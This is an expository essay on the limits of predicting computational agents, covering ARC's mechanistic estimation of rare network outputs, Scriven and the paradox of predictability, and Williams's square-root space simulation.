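Wolfram suspected that human brains are irreducible and that this is why people seem to have free will. Lloyd reached a similar view from the time hierarchy theorem. Krumm and Müller object that both arguments are about how quickly someone could predict a decision, which they think is irrelevant to whether the decision is free.

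Krumm and Müller imagine a cook, John, who could make thousands of different breakfasts. One evening, scientists scan his apartment and his brain, lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, and let the computer simulate his night and morning. John wakes up, thinks of his late Canadian wife, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The computer works out the same breakfast from the evening's data alone. Whether it finished half an hour before John woke or the following week, he has the same reason to worry, since it got the answer without access to that morning's thoughts. Krumm and Müller argue that he should instead ask whether the simulation contained a counterpart of those thoughts. If it did, and if "John" means the pattern of thoughts and feelings rather than the matter in his apartment, then John was also the source of the decision in the safe.

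They call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if any machine that reproduces its outputs must typically run an almost exact copy of it step by step, however long that takes. They conjecture that the property is common, and most of their paper is an attempt to state the conjecture precisely.

A universal machine need not simulate every program step by step, because one can be built to recognise the prime-finding program and skip the work. Krumm and Müller therefore require step-by-step simulation only for a sufficiently varied collection of programs. To define what it means for one machine's run to contain another's, they try requiring a simple function that computes the target's current state from the simulator's.

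This definition admits too much. A reading function could take the count, t, from a machine that only counts, run the target for t steps itself and return the result, so the counter would qualify as a simulation of every program. Requiring the reading function to be fast doesn't exclude this. The definition also rules out some faithful simulations. A simulator could copy the target faithfully while encrypting nearly all of the target's memory, using a key that takes exponentially long to compute, and no simple function could then read the target's state. Krumm and Müller suggest that similar states of the target should correspond to similar states of the simulator, but they don't rigorously define "similar", and they leave the conjecture unsettled.

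The criticism of Lloyd seems right about free will, but for forecasting it matters a great deal whether the computer finishes before John eats breakfast. The conjecture also covers only machines that reproduce a program's output on every input. Even if it is true, someone who knows John well might guess his breakfast on most mornings, as Lloyd's wife did with Lloyd's lunch.

### More processors, same clock

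A predictor without a shortcut might save time by using many processors at once. This works well for some tasks. With 500,000 processors, one can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Complexity theorists regard a problem as efficiently parallelisable if, on an input of length n, a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of n can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of log n. They call this class of problems NC.

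Other tasks seem hard to speed up by adding processors. One example is finding the final output of a circuit, given the circuit and its inputs. The circuit is made of simple gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit, for example 1 if both its inputs are 1. One processor can easily find the final output by going through the gates in order. But if the gates form a long chain, each gate needs the output of the one before it, and there is no obvious way for a second processor to speed this up.

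This circuit value problem is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. A problem in P is P-complete if one can translate every other problem in P into it using very little memory, and such translations are easy to parallelise. An efficient parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. Most theorists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Forecasting programs from their code is just as hard to parallelise, because one can turn a run of T steps into a circuit with about one layer of gates per step.

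The slow predictor from earlier needs two seconds to simulate a one-second run of its target, so it needs over an hour to prepare all 2,048 answers in advance. With 2,048 processors of the same speed, it could run all the simulations at once and finish in two seconds. If the questions have forty bits, however, preparing every answer is infeasible. If the predictor also sees each question only when the target does, it has one second to run a two-second simulation. The extra processors might save some time by sharing the overhead, for example by searching the target's table of rules together. But unless there is a shortcut, they can't begin step 500 until they have the result of step 499. If they are no faster than the target's own processor, even a simulation with no overhead would only finish at the same time as the target.

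P-completeness is evidence against very large speedups in the worst case. A P-complete problem may still allow a useful speedup, such as a tenfold one, and an individual target may be much easier to predict. For example, a predictor can do the additions in parallel or skip them for the program that adds numbers one at a time, even though that program looks as sequential as a chain of gates.

### Estimating averages from the code

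A predictor often wants to know how frequently a target does something rather than what it will do next. Anyone with the code can estimate this by sampling, or running the target on many random inputs and counting. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs. Sampling is especially poor for rare events, because a thousand runs will probably miss an event that happens once in a million.

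The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, is trying to get such averages from the structure of the target instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. Estimating this by sampling catastrophes would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. Multiplying those estimates works only if the conditions are independent. If they shared a single cause and always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The predictor therefore needs to learn from the code that the conditions are independent.

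ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about the target's structure, although it has no formal definition of the term. Suppose the only structural argument about a program is a crude one that its average output is 0, but the program outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others, until there was a structural reason to think that the inputs behave alike.

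ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as sampling for about the same amount of computing. The estimator is given the network's weights and an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than the list of weights. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer a question about the network chosen at random from far too many to list. ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling would do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

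The principle is very ambitious, with one version covering every program that runs for at most a million steps. That wouldn't contradict the time hierarchy theorem, because the estimator has enough time to run the program many times and also receives advice about it. But advice is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has another version in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as the training itself.

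### ARC's tests on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in most of the tests, replaces negative results with zero. The number of units in a layer is the network's width, n. The researchers chose the weights at random and did not train the networks. The task was to estimate a network's average output from its weights, over inputs drawn at random from a bell curve.

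One can calculate a single unit's average output without running anything. If the unit's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after replacing negatives with zero is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. If a unit in the next layer doubles one such output and subtracts another, its sum has an average of 2 × 0.399 − 0.399, which is again 0.399. To calculate that unit's average output after it replaces negatives with zero, one also needs to know how widely the sum varies, which depends on how strongly the two outputs are correlated.

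ARC's algorithm, cumulant propagation, works through the network one layer at a time, tracking numbers called cumulants that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm uses an exact rule for weighted sums and a polynomial approximation for the step that replaces negative values with zero. It drops cumulants above some order K, which works because they tend to be small in wide random networks.

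Each additional order reduces the squared error by a factor of about n, but in the basic version it also requires about n times as much computation. Sampling has the same tradeoff. An improved algorithm stores the higher cumulants compactly, which saves a further factor of n. To reach a squared error of ε<sup>2</sup>, sampling takes on the order of n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> steps, whereas the improved algorithm takes n/ε<sup>2</sup>. Wu and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth, on average over the random weights, if ε<sup>2</sup> is at most about 1/n<sup>2</sup>. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial to its weighted sum, although the experiments didn't need this assumption.

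They then compared both methods with a reference average from about 17 billion samples for each network. The results for width 256 depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Best cumulant methods compared with sampling, for equal computing |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller squared error |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The most striking results were for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the four-layer networks so that each output was 1 if a certain sum exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computing, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that, and it beat all the alternatives for events up to nearly 10,000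 times rarer.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. ARC expects better code to fix this, but for now a predictor with a deadline might be better off sampling.

Depth is a harder problem. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve the algorithm. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The main networks in the first phase were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

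*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey, gives some idea of how far analytic methods trailed sampling. One team improved the cumulant method and cut its error at layer 32 by 77 per cent compared with ARC's third-order version. Its error was still 7.94 times that of a sampler that used 66,048 evenly spread inputs instead of random ones. Another contestant replaced the estimated means and covariances in such a method with the true values at every layer, and calculated that it would still have placed only about fifth. jamesrahenry also found that the depth at which sampling overtakes an analytic method rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024, which fits the theory's prediction that width helps analytic methods. For the second phase, the organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better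 chance.

The gap between random networks and trained ones, which are the ones people want to forecast, is even larger. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm may drop them. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network stopped being random as it learned. ARC says that designing good estimators of this kind is challenging even for tiny trained networks.

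Methods that use a model's weights have beaten plain sampling on a narrower task, estimating how often small language models of one to four layers produce a particular rare output. ARC's Jacob Hilton discussed this work in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. The inputs are another obstacle. The random networks received inputs from a known formula, but we have only examples of the questions people ask ChatGPT. ARC says it still needs a way to handle such inputs.

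## What happens when the agent can work out the prediction?

If an agent works out the prediction before it acts, it can do something else. A fraudster might run a bank's detection program before deciding how to move the money, and a chess player might try to work out what the opponent expects. In the 1960s philosophers argued about whether this makes some agents impossible to predict, and the answer turned out to depend on how much computing each side can do.

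### An argument for unpredictable agents

The philosopher Michael Scriven started from forecasts that fail because people find out about them. For example, an insurance agent refuses to sell collision cover to a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and proves the agent wrong. Forecasters can usually avoid this by keeping their forecasts secret, but Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that secrecy doesn't help if the target can work out the forecast unaided.

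He imagines someone choosing between two or more options, and makes three assumptions:

- She chooses rationally and is able to carry out any of the options.
- She wants to surprise the predictor more than she wants any particular option. If the options are worth 5 and 8 to her, for example, a surprise must be worth more than 3, so that she prefers the worse option whenever the predictor expects the better one.
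- She knows all the predictor's data, and can calculate whatever follows from them before she has to choose.

Suppose an agent wants to defy any prediction of her choice, and the data imply, correctly, that she will choose tea. She can draw the same conclusion from the same data, so she chooses coffee, which makes the conclusion false. Scriven infers that the data must imply either a false forecast or no forecast.

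Working out a forecast and then reversing it doesn't help the predictor, because the agent can calculate the reversal too. She avoids whatever forecast the predictor finally settles on. If she has only two options, a second predictor might do better by forecasting the opposite of the first, since she can't prove both wrong. Scriven says that, in general, she can defeat one fewer predictor than she has options.

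### The hidden premise

A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a gap in the argument. If a predictor fails because it ran out of time, we learn only that this predictor was too weak. To show that nobody could predict the target, Scriven needs a predictor with perfect data, no errors and enough computing to finish. The avoider needs all of these too, or she might never work out the prediction.

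Even if the predictor and the agent both have perfect data and make no errors, the amount of computing each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both. Scriven assumed that there is. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

Suppose, as before, that simulating one step of another program takes ten steps. The predictor and the avoider each run a copy of the other. If the avoider runs out of steps, it makes a default choice, and if the predictor runs out, it makes a default guess.

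| Predictor has | Predictor needs | Avoider has | Avoider needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 100,000 | The predictor finishes and is right |
| 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | The avoider finishes and escapes |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Neither finishes |

In the first row, the predictor sees its copy of the avoider run out of steps and make the default choice, so it forecasts that choice. In the second row, the avoider sees its copy of the predictor run out of steps and make the default guess, so it does the opposite. In the third row, both sides are guessing, and the predictor may be right by chance.

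The predictor and the avoider cannot both finish, because each would need at least ten times as many steps as the other. The predictor would then need at least a hundred times as many steps as it has.

Lewis and Richardson draw two graphs, with the avoider's computing along the bottom and the predictor's up the side. Each side finishes in the region where it has enough computing for the amount the other has. In the graph where the premise is true, the two regions overlap at the upper right, where both sides have a lot of computing. This would happen if each side could somehow forecast the other in half as many steps as the other takes, so that with 10,000 steps each, both would need only 5,000. In the graph where the premise is false, the regions never meet. If forecasting takes ten times as many steps as the other side takes, a wide wedge separates the regions, and neither side finishes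 there.

The regions cannot overlap if the predictor's calculations are exact. If a predictor with perfect data and the avoider both finished, the prediction would have to be right, because the predictor made no errors, and also wrong, because the avoider would make it so. Lewis and Richardson therefore treat Scriven's argument as a proof that the premise is false. No shortcut can help the avoider in the first row, because the predictor's copy of it does whatever the avoider does in 500 steps, and the predictor sees the final choice.

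The premise is easy to accept by accident, because it resembles two true claims:

- For every avoider with a limited number of steps, some predictor can predict it. With a tenfold overhead, an avoider with 1 million steps loses to a predictor with 10 million.
- For every predictor with a limited number of steps, some avoider can escape it. The predictor with 10 million steps loses to an avoider with 100 million.

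These results don't imply that both sides can finish against each other, even though each can do enough computing to finish against a given opponent. Similarly, every number has a larger one, but two numbers can't each be larger than the other. Lewis and Richardson compare the problem to an arms race in which each of two countries needs more weapons than the other to feel safe, so no pair of arsenals will satisfy both.

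Scriven wanted to show that a single avoider could escape every possible predictor, but without the premise he shows only that each predictor has some avoider that escapes it. His comparison with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem suggests the weaker result. Gödel proved that each formal system of certain kinds leaves some formula unprovable. As Scriven points out, this doesn't mean that any one formula is unprovable in every system.

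### An avoider with no limit

Scriven could reply that the avoider has no fixed limit on its steps. It puts off its choice until it has either worked out the forecast or found that the predictor cannot finish. If the predictor has 10 million steps, for example, the avoider can take 100 million. Lewis and Richardson agree that no predictor with a finite number of steps could forecast such an avoider. They accept that an avoider could have any limit, however high, but deny that it could have none.

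Their reason is that if an avoider can be unlimited, a predictor can be too. Suppose both are, and neither stops until it has finished. If one finished, the other would have only a finite calculation to copy, so it would eventually finish too. Both would then have finished, and the Compatibility Premise is that this is possible. So if the premise is false, neither ever stops. The unlimited avoider must therefore be able to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny anything could do, even in principle.

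A deadline weakens the reply further. Scriven assumed that the avoider works out the forecast before it must choose. An avoider with one minute to choose could do unlimited computation only if it could compute infinitely fast.

When a prediction has a deadline, success depends on how fast the predictor is relative to its target. The statistician I. J. Good took this approach in *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971), which Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) lists among the replies to Scriven. The slow predictor from earlier needs two seconds to simulate a one-second run of its target, but a predictor four times as fast would finish with half a second to spare. If being free meant being unpredictable, the same person would be free relative to the slow predictor and unfree relative to the fast one. That seems a good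 reason not to define freedom as unpredictability, but it is still reasonable to treat predictability as relative to the predictor's speed.

### When the predictor must announce its forecast

An avoider needs almost no computing if someone tells it the forecast. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that flashes red when someone enters the forecast "green" and green when someone enters "red". The avoider in the table needed ten times as many steps as the predictor, but this box needs only a simple circuit. Extra computing doesn't help the predictor, because either forecast it entered would be false.

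In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács gives a version with a deadline. A superintelligent computer must press a button by 11:59 to forecast which of two bulbs will be lit at noon. A sensor detects which button the computer pressed and lights the other bulb. The deadline stops the computer from waiting until the sensor no longer has time to react.

Anyone who doesn't have to enter a forecast can easily predict the box. If Bob enters "green", Alice can write "red" on a slip of paper and be right. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that even the predictor that must announce a forecast can have the right answer in its memory. If it is about to enter "green", it can work out that the light will be red, but if it entered "red" instead, the light would not be red.

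An agent that sees a forecast of its behaviour can defy it even if the forecast is a probability. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a hypothetical machine that predicts people with 99 per cent accuracy as long as they don't see its forecasts. Bob, a rebel, refuses to do anything he is told he has at least a 50 per cent chance of doing, and does anything with a lower announced chance. If the machine announces 90 per cent, for example, he refuses. The machine can limit its error by announcing a chance close to 50 per cent, but that forecast is no more informative than a coin toss.

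Many people don't mind acting as others expect, though, and a predictor can sometimes allow for the effect of announcing a prediction. Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's proof that, under some conditions, a pollster can publish a correct forecast of a vote even though the forecast changes the vote. Suppose some voters back the underdog, so that a candidate's share of the vote will be 65 per cent minus a quarter of the share the pollster publishes. If the pollster publishes 52 per cent, the candidate gets 65 − 13 = 52 per cent.

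Scriven objects that voters may react abruptly when the forecast winner changes. Say 52 per cent support a candidate, but 4 per cent of all voters will abandon her if the forecast gives her a majority. If the pollster publishes a figure above 50, she gets 48 per cent; otherwise she gets 52. So no published figure is correct, even if the pollster knows exactly how everyone will react.

Distinguishing announced from hidden forecasts also reveals a gap in a demonstration by Scriven. He asks a predictor which way he, Scriven, will turn his head, left or right, and then turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that no guess matched is only 1 in 1,024. Scriven concludes that he can falsify any forecast announced to him, which seems right. He then says he could also falsify a hidden forecast by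 working it out and announcing it to himself. But this assumes he has enough computing to work it out, as Lewis and Richardson's hidden premise does.

A predictor's actions can reveal its forecast even if it never states it. The insurance agent revealed his forecast by turning the driver down. Scriven advises a predictor with secret, useful data about an opponent not to act on them until there is a lot to gain. Acting on the data may alert the opponent that the predictor knows more than expected, and the opponent may then improve its own calculations or start choosing at random.

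### The modern paradox of predictability

The red and green box raises a puzzle about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, someone who knew the complete state of the world and its laws should be able to forecast what the box will do. Yet nobody can give the box a correct forecast. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability and disagree about what causes it.

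Takács summarises an influential 2010 diagnosis of the paradox by Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers. They argue that it requires a predictor that is part of the physical universe and a target that somehow learns the forecast and then does the opposite. They give the predictor unlimited knowledge and computing power to show that more of either wouldn't help. An observer outside the universe, who could not affect the target, could still forecast its behaviour correctly, so that behaviour is predictable in principle.

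The two pairs of writers are mostly describing different situations, so this conflicts less than it seems to with Lewis and Richardson's view that computing power is decisive. Ismael explains that computing speed matters if the avoider has to work out a hidden forecast, but not if the predictor has to reveal it. An announced forecast reaches the box before it acts, however long the predictor took to produce it.

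Ismael adds that no predictor inside the universe could know enough to forecast everything. Only the whole past determines the future, and a predictor can never observe all of it. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so a predictor on Earth at noon cannot have seen a solar flare that began at 11:55, although the flare could affect a radio at 12:04. In relativity, more of these unseen influences can arrive at every later moment.

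This does limit forecasting, but solving the paradox doesn't seem to depend on it. One can know everything relevant about a well-shielded box and still be unable to give it a correct forecast. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, also argue that the paradox can be solved without denying that a perfect predictor could exist. They compare it to the claim "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because you hear this you will not have eggs." The claim is inconsistent, and seeing why doesn't require a theory about the limits of knowledge. On this view, a perfect predictor could exist but could never give a correct forecast to a box that works properly.

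Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to computation instead. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that it has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem. If the target can run the predictor's method on itself and do the opposite, the method fails, even if nobody tells the target anything and the predictor is outside the universe. Rummens replies that computation can't be the source of every case, because in some clear examples of the paradox everyone can work out what will happen. The red and green box seems to be one. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but considers it too artificial to reveal much about how people predict one another.

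Rummens seems right about the box. Gijsbers's argument applies better to Scriven's avoider, which has to run the predictor's method itself. But Turing's proof, like the diagonal argument for the time hierarchy theorems, shows only that each method gets some target wrong. If the method finishes, another predictor with enough steps to simulate that target can still predict it.

Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that the paradox is really about predicting oneself. Reading a perfect forecast of his own decision on a screen changes the state of Peter's brain, so the forecast may no longer hold. But that change need not affect what he does. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that someone whose friend confidently predicts she will adopt a child can believe the prediction and still decide to adopt.

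Ismael makes a related criticism of Lloyd's theory that we feel free because predicting our decisions takes at least as much work as making them. Even if Peter had a very fast way to predict himself, he could treat the result as more information and do the opposite. Ismael thinks this ability explains the feeling of freedom better than Lloyd's computational argument. The ability makes the speed of prediction irrelevant, but only for someone who wants to defy the forecast.

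### Blocking predictions for a limited time

An agent may only need to stay unpredictable until it has finished deciding. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, describes a way to do this, called the finite diagonal step:

1. Choose a prediction method and a number of steps, N.
2. Run the method for N steps.
3. If it reaches any prediction about the agent's action, do something else.
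4. Otherwise, decide in the normal way.

If the method is sound, meaning it never proves anything false, it can't prove within N steps what the agent will do, because the agent would then do something else. So the agent never carries out its threat in step 3. The method might still predict the agent correctly after N steps.

Nesov wants the step mainly to protect agents from their own reasoning. He considers agents that choose by proving statements of the form "if I do this, I get that". Suppose such an agent can get $10 by opening door 1 or $5 by opening door 2. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent opens door 2, the statement "if I open door 1, I get $0" is true. An agent that proved this statement before the one about the $10 would open door 2, and its choice would make the misleading statement true.

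To prevent this, the agent goes through proofs in order of length. Suppose the useful statements, "door 1 gives $10" and "door 2 gives $5", both have proofs of length L or less. Setting N high enough to cover all proofs up to that length stops the agent from proving what it will do before it finds the useful statements. But it could still find the misleading statement that door 1 gives $0. It could then combine that proof with the proof that door 1 gives $10 to show that it won't open door 1. The combined proof would be slightly longer than 2L, so Nesov raises N to cover proofs of that length too. The agent would then find the combined proof during the protected period and open door 1. A sound method can't prove something that the agent would then make false, so the agent can't have found the misleading statement.

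This protection takes computing time. If proofs are strings of 0s and 1s and the agent tries them all, it must check about 2 million strings to cover lengths up to 20 bits, and about 2 trillion, a million times as many, to cover lengths up to 40 bits. Useful proofs about real programs would be far longer than 20 bits.

The agent's designer also has to know L in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that N is part of the agent's own code, so raising N might make proofs about the agent longer, which would require a higher N. Nesov agreed that this could happen. The designer needs a bound on L that still holds after N is raised, and some agents may not have one.

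Finally, the protection works only against methods that the agent knows and can run. If the method is unsound, it may wrongly predict that the agent will open door 1, and the agent will then open door 2 and needlessly lose $5. A predictor with enough steps can also simulate the whole procedure, including the N protected steps, and so predict the agent's choice. If an agent uses a million steps for protection and another million to decide, and simulating each step takes ten steps, then anyone who has its code and inputs and can run 20 million steps before it acts can predict what it will do.

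## How much memory does a predictor need?

A predictor that directly simulates a target for 10<sup>12</sup> steps may need a trillion memory cells to hold what the target writes. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant found a way to simulate t steps with about t/log t cells, or 25 billion for this target. Nobody improved on this for machines with several tapes until Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced it to about √(t log t) cells, or 6 million for this target, ignoring constant factors.

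*Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), Das's notes on one of Williams's talks, reports that Williams would have bet against such a result. The 1975 method stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed. Theorists had proved that this strategy can't bring memory use below t/log t, and many took that as a sign that no other strategy could either.

### How the simulation saves memory

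Williams divides the target's run into time blocks of b steps and its tapes into tape blocks of b cells. A head moves at most b cells in b steps, so in each time block it touches only one or two blocks of its tape. To compute the last time block, the simulator therefore needs only the target's state at the end of the previous time block and the contents of a few tape blocks as the target last left them. Each of these comes from an earlier time block, which in turn depends on a few earlier ones. The dependencies form a tree, with the final answer at the root and the input and blank tape at the leaves.

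The tree is enormous because the same time block appears in it many times, but the simulator never writes the whole tree down. It computes each value when needed and erases it afterwards. The obvious way of doing this saves no memory, because the tree can be t/b levels deep and storing b bits at every level of one branch takes about t cells.

The saving comes from an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024, which uses the same few registers at every level, even while they hold other data. Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose register A holds 3 and register B holds 5, and both numbers must still be there at the end. The simulator wants to add the product xy to a third register, and it has subroutines that can add x to A and y to B, or subtract them again. It multiplies the contents of A and B at four different moments and combines the results:

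(3 + x)(5 + y) − (3 + x)5 − 3(5 + y) + 3 × 5 = xy

If x is 2 and y is 4, this is 45 − 25 − 27 + 15 = 8. The old contents cancel out, and A and B end up holding 3 and 5 again. The simulator has multiplied x by y without needing an empty register for either. Cook and Mertz do something similar with polynomials that describe what happens at a node of the tree. Each level then has to store only which moment it has reached, which takes about log b bits instead of b.

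The total is about b cells for the registers, plus (t/b) log b for the record of moments. Longer blocks need larger registers but a shorter record, and the two balance when b is about √(t log t). For 10<sup>12</sup> steps, the registers take about 6 million cells. The tree is 160,000 levels deep, and the record takes about 23 bits for each level, which adds nearly 4 million bits.

The simulator also has to determine which tape blocks each time block uses, so it tries every possible pattern of head movements between blocks. If a pattern is wrong, some node of the tree detects a head in the wrong place and returns a failure signal. The signal passes up to the root, and the simulator tries the next pattern.

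### What the saving costs

Computing each value at one level requires recomputing the values below it several times. If each level called the next only four times, 160,000 levels would require 4<sup>160,000</sup> calls. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of Williams's simulation as 2 to the power of a constant times √(t log t). If the constant is 1, the number of steps needed to simulate our target has nearly two million digits.

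So the theorem doesn't help a predictor with a deadline. Williams asks whether moderate memory savings are possible with only a moderate increase in running time. The main obstacle is that evaluating the polynomial for a block of b steps takes time exponential in b.

The method also doesn't help with targets that use little memory. A predictor can directly simulate a target that uses 300 cells in not much more than 300, even if the target runs for a trillion steps. For the earlier target, which uses 300 cells and runs for 1,000 steps, √(t log t) is about 100. The memory-limited predictor had 100 free cells, but at this size the constant factors would almost certainly cancel the saving.

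Henzinger and colleagues study a predictor that can borrow memory, such as a disk full of someone else's files. The predictor may change the contents as it works but must restore them by the end. Borrowing lowers the free memory needed to about √t cells, or a million for our target, and shortens the time somewhat. But the borrowed memory grows faster than any fixed power of t, so for long runs it is far larger than the target could fill.

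### Extensions in 2026

Williams's theorem covers machines with several tapes. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, listed general random-access machines and machines that use chance or quantum effects among the open cases. Researchers have since made progress on all of them.

Henzinger and colleagues report that in September 2026, OpenAI showed how to simulate t steps of a one-tape machine in about t<sup>2/5</sup> cells. The previous record, √t, dated from 1968. Because imitating a random-access machine on one tape roughly squares the number of steps, a predictor needs about t<sup>4/5</sup> cells for a random-access target. Williams had listed both improvements as open questions a year earlier. Williams (2026) announces further generalisations, proved with Danil Sibgatullin, in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*.

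Williams's method is hard to apply to targets that toss coins because it recomputes the same time block repeatedly. The coins would have to fall the same way each time, and recording them could take a cell for every step. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* avoids this by counting exactly how many of the possible coin sequences lead to "yes". The saving is small, and the same paper gives a reason to think exact counting can't do much better, because a simulation of this kind in t<sup>0.99</sup> cells would refute a weak version of the exponential time hypothesis that remains open. A larger saving would have to use the fact that one of the target's answers is clearly more likely than the other.

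| Target | Memory for t steps | For 10<sup>12</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| Several tapes, 1975 method | t/log t | 25 billion cells |
| Several tapes, Williams | √(t log t) | 6 million |
| One tape, OpenAI | t<sup>2/5</sup>, times powers of log t | 63,000, times powers of 40 |
| Random access, OpenAI | t<sup>4/5</sup>, times powers of log t | 4 billion, times powers of 40 |
| Several tapes and coin tosses | t/√(log t) | 160 billion |

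The powers of log t may matter a great deal. When log t is 40, even a factor of its square would multiply the random-access figure by 1,600, to 6 trillion cells, which is more than the target could fill.

Williams's theorem also shows that a target with little memory can be slow to predict. Suppose a predictor receives a program, an input and a number k, and must say whether the program will halt without using more than k cells. Williams proves that no tape machine can always answer in k<sup>1.99</sup> steps. Theorists expect the number of steps needed to be far higher, because a program limited to k cells can run for a number of steps exponential in k without repeating itself.

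### Learning a target by watching it

All these predictors have the target's code. A predictor without it needs memory for a different purpose, to keep track of what it has learned. Game theorists study this with a repeated game called matching pennies. In every round, the predictor and the target each choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the target wins if they differ.

Each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, each with a move attached to it. After each round, the automaton goes to a new state that depends on its current state and the opponent's move. Both sides choose their automata before the game, possibly at random, and the automata then play forever. The predictor's score is the share of rounds it wins in the long run, and it can always get half by guessing at random.

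*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) shows that a predictor needs no more states than its target if it knows the target's table of states. The predictor keeps a copy of the target, updates it after every round, and plays whatever the copy is about to play.

Without the table, an automaton moderately larger than its target gains almost nothing. Ben-Porath proves that if the target has n states and the predictor has n^k states, for any fixed k, the predictor's guaranteed share tends to one half as n grows. The same holds whenever the predictor's number of states grows more slowly than every exponential in n.

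In the proof, the target picks a random string of n bits and plays it over and over, ignoring the opponent. Suppose n is 1,000 and the predictor has 1,000<sup>3</sup>, or a billion, states. Whichever state the predictor is in when a pass through the string begins, its guesses depend only on the bits it has seen in that pass, so each guess is right with probability one half. By a standard bound for coin tosses, the chance of more than 620 correct guesses out of 1,000 is under 1 in 3 trillion. Multiplying by the billion possible starting states gives a chance of at most about 1 in 3,000 that even one of them does so well. The predictor will therefore almost certainly guess no more than 62 per cent of the bits correctly in any pass, however many times it has seen the string.

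Even with a billion states, the predictor can't memorise the string. The string contains 1,000 bits, and the predictor can carry only about 30 bits from one pass to the next, since 2<sup>30</sup> is about a billion.

An automaton exponentially larger than its n-state target can win. Ben-Porath's construction lists every possible n-state target and plays the perfect response to the first. Losing a round rules that target out, so the automaton moves to the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches the right one and never loses again.

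### How large is large enough?

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold at about 2<sup>n</sup> states. Neyman had shown in the 1990s that a predictor with 2.001<sup>n</sup> states wins practically every round when n is large. The 2008 paper proves that the success rate does not jump suddenly at 2<sup>n</sup>. A predictor with 1.999<sup>n</sup> states still wins nearly all the time, but its success rate stays below 100 per cent by a small fixed margin.

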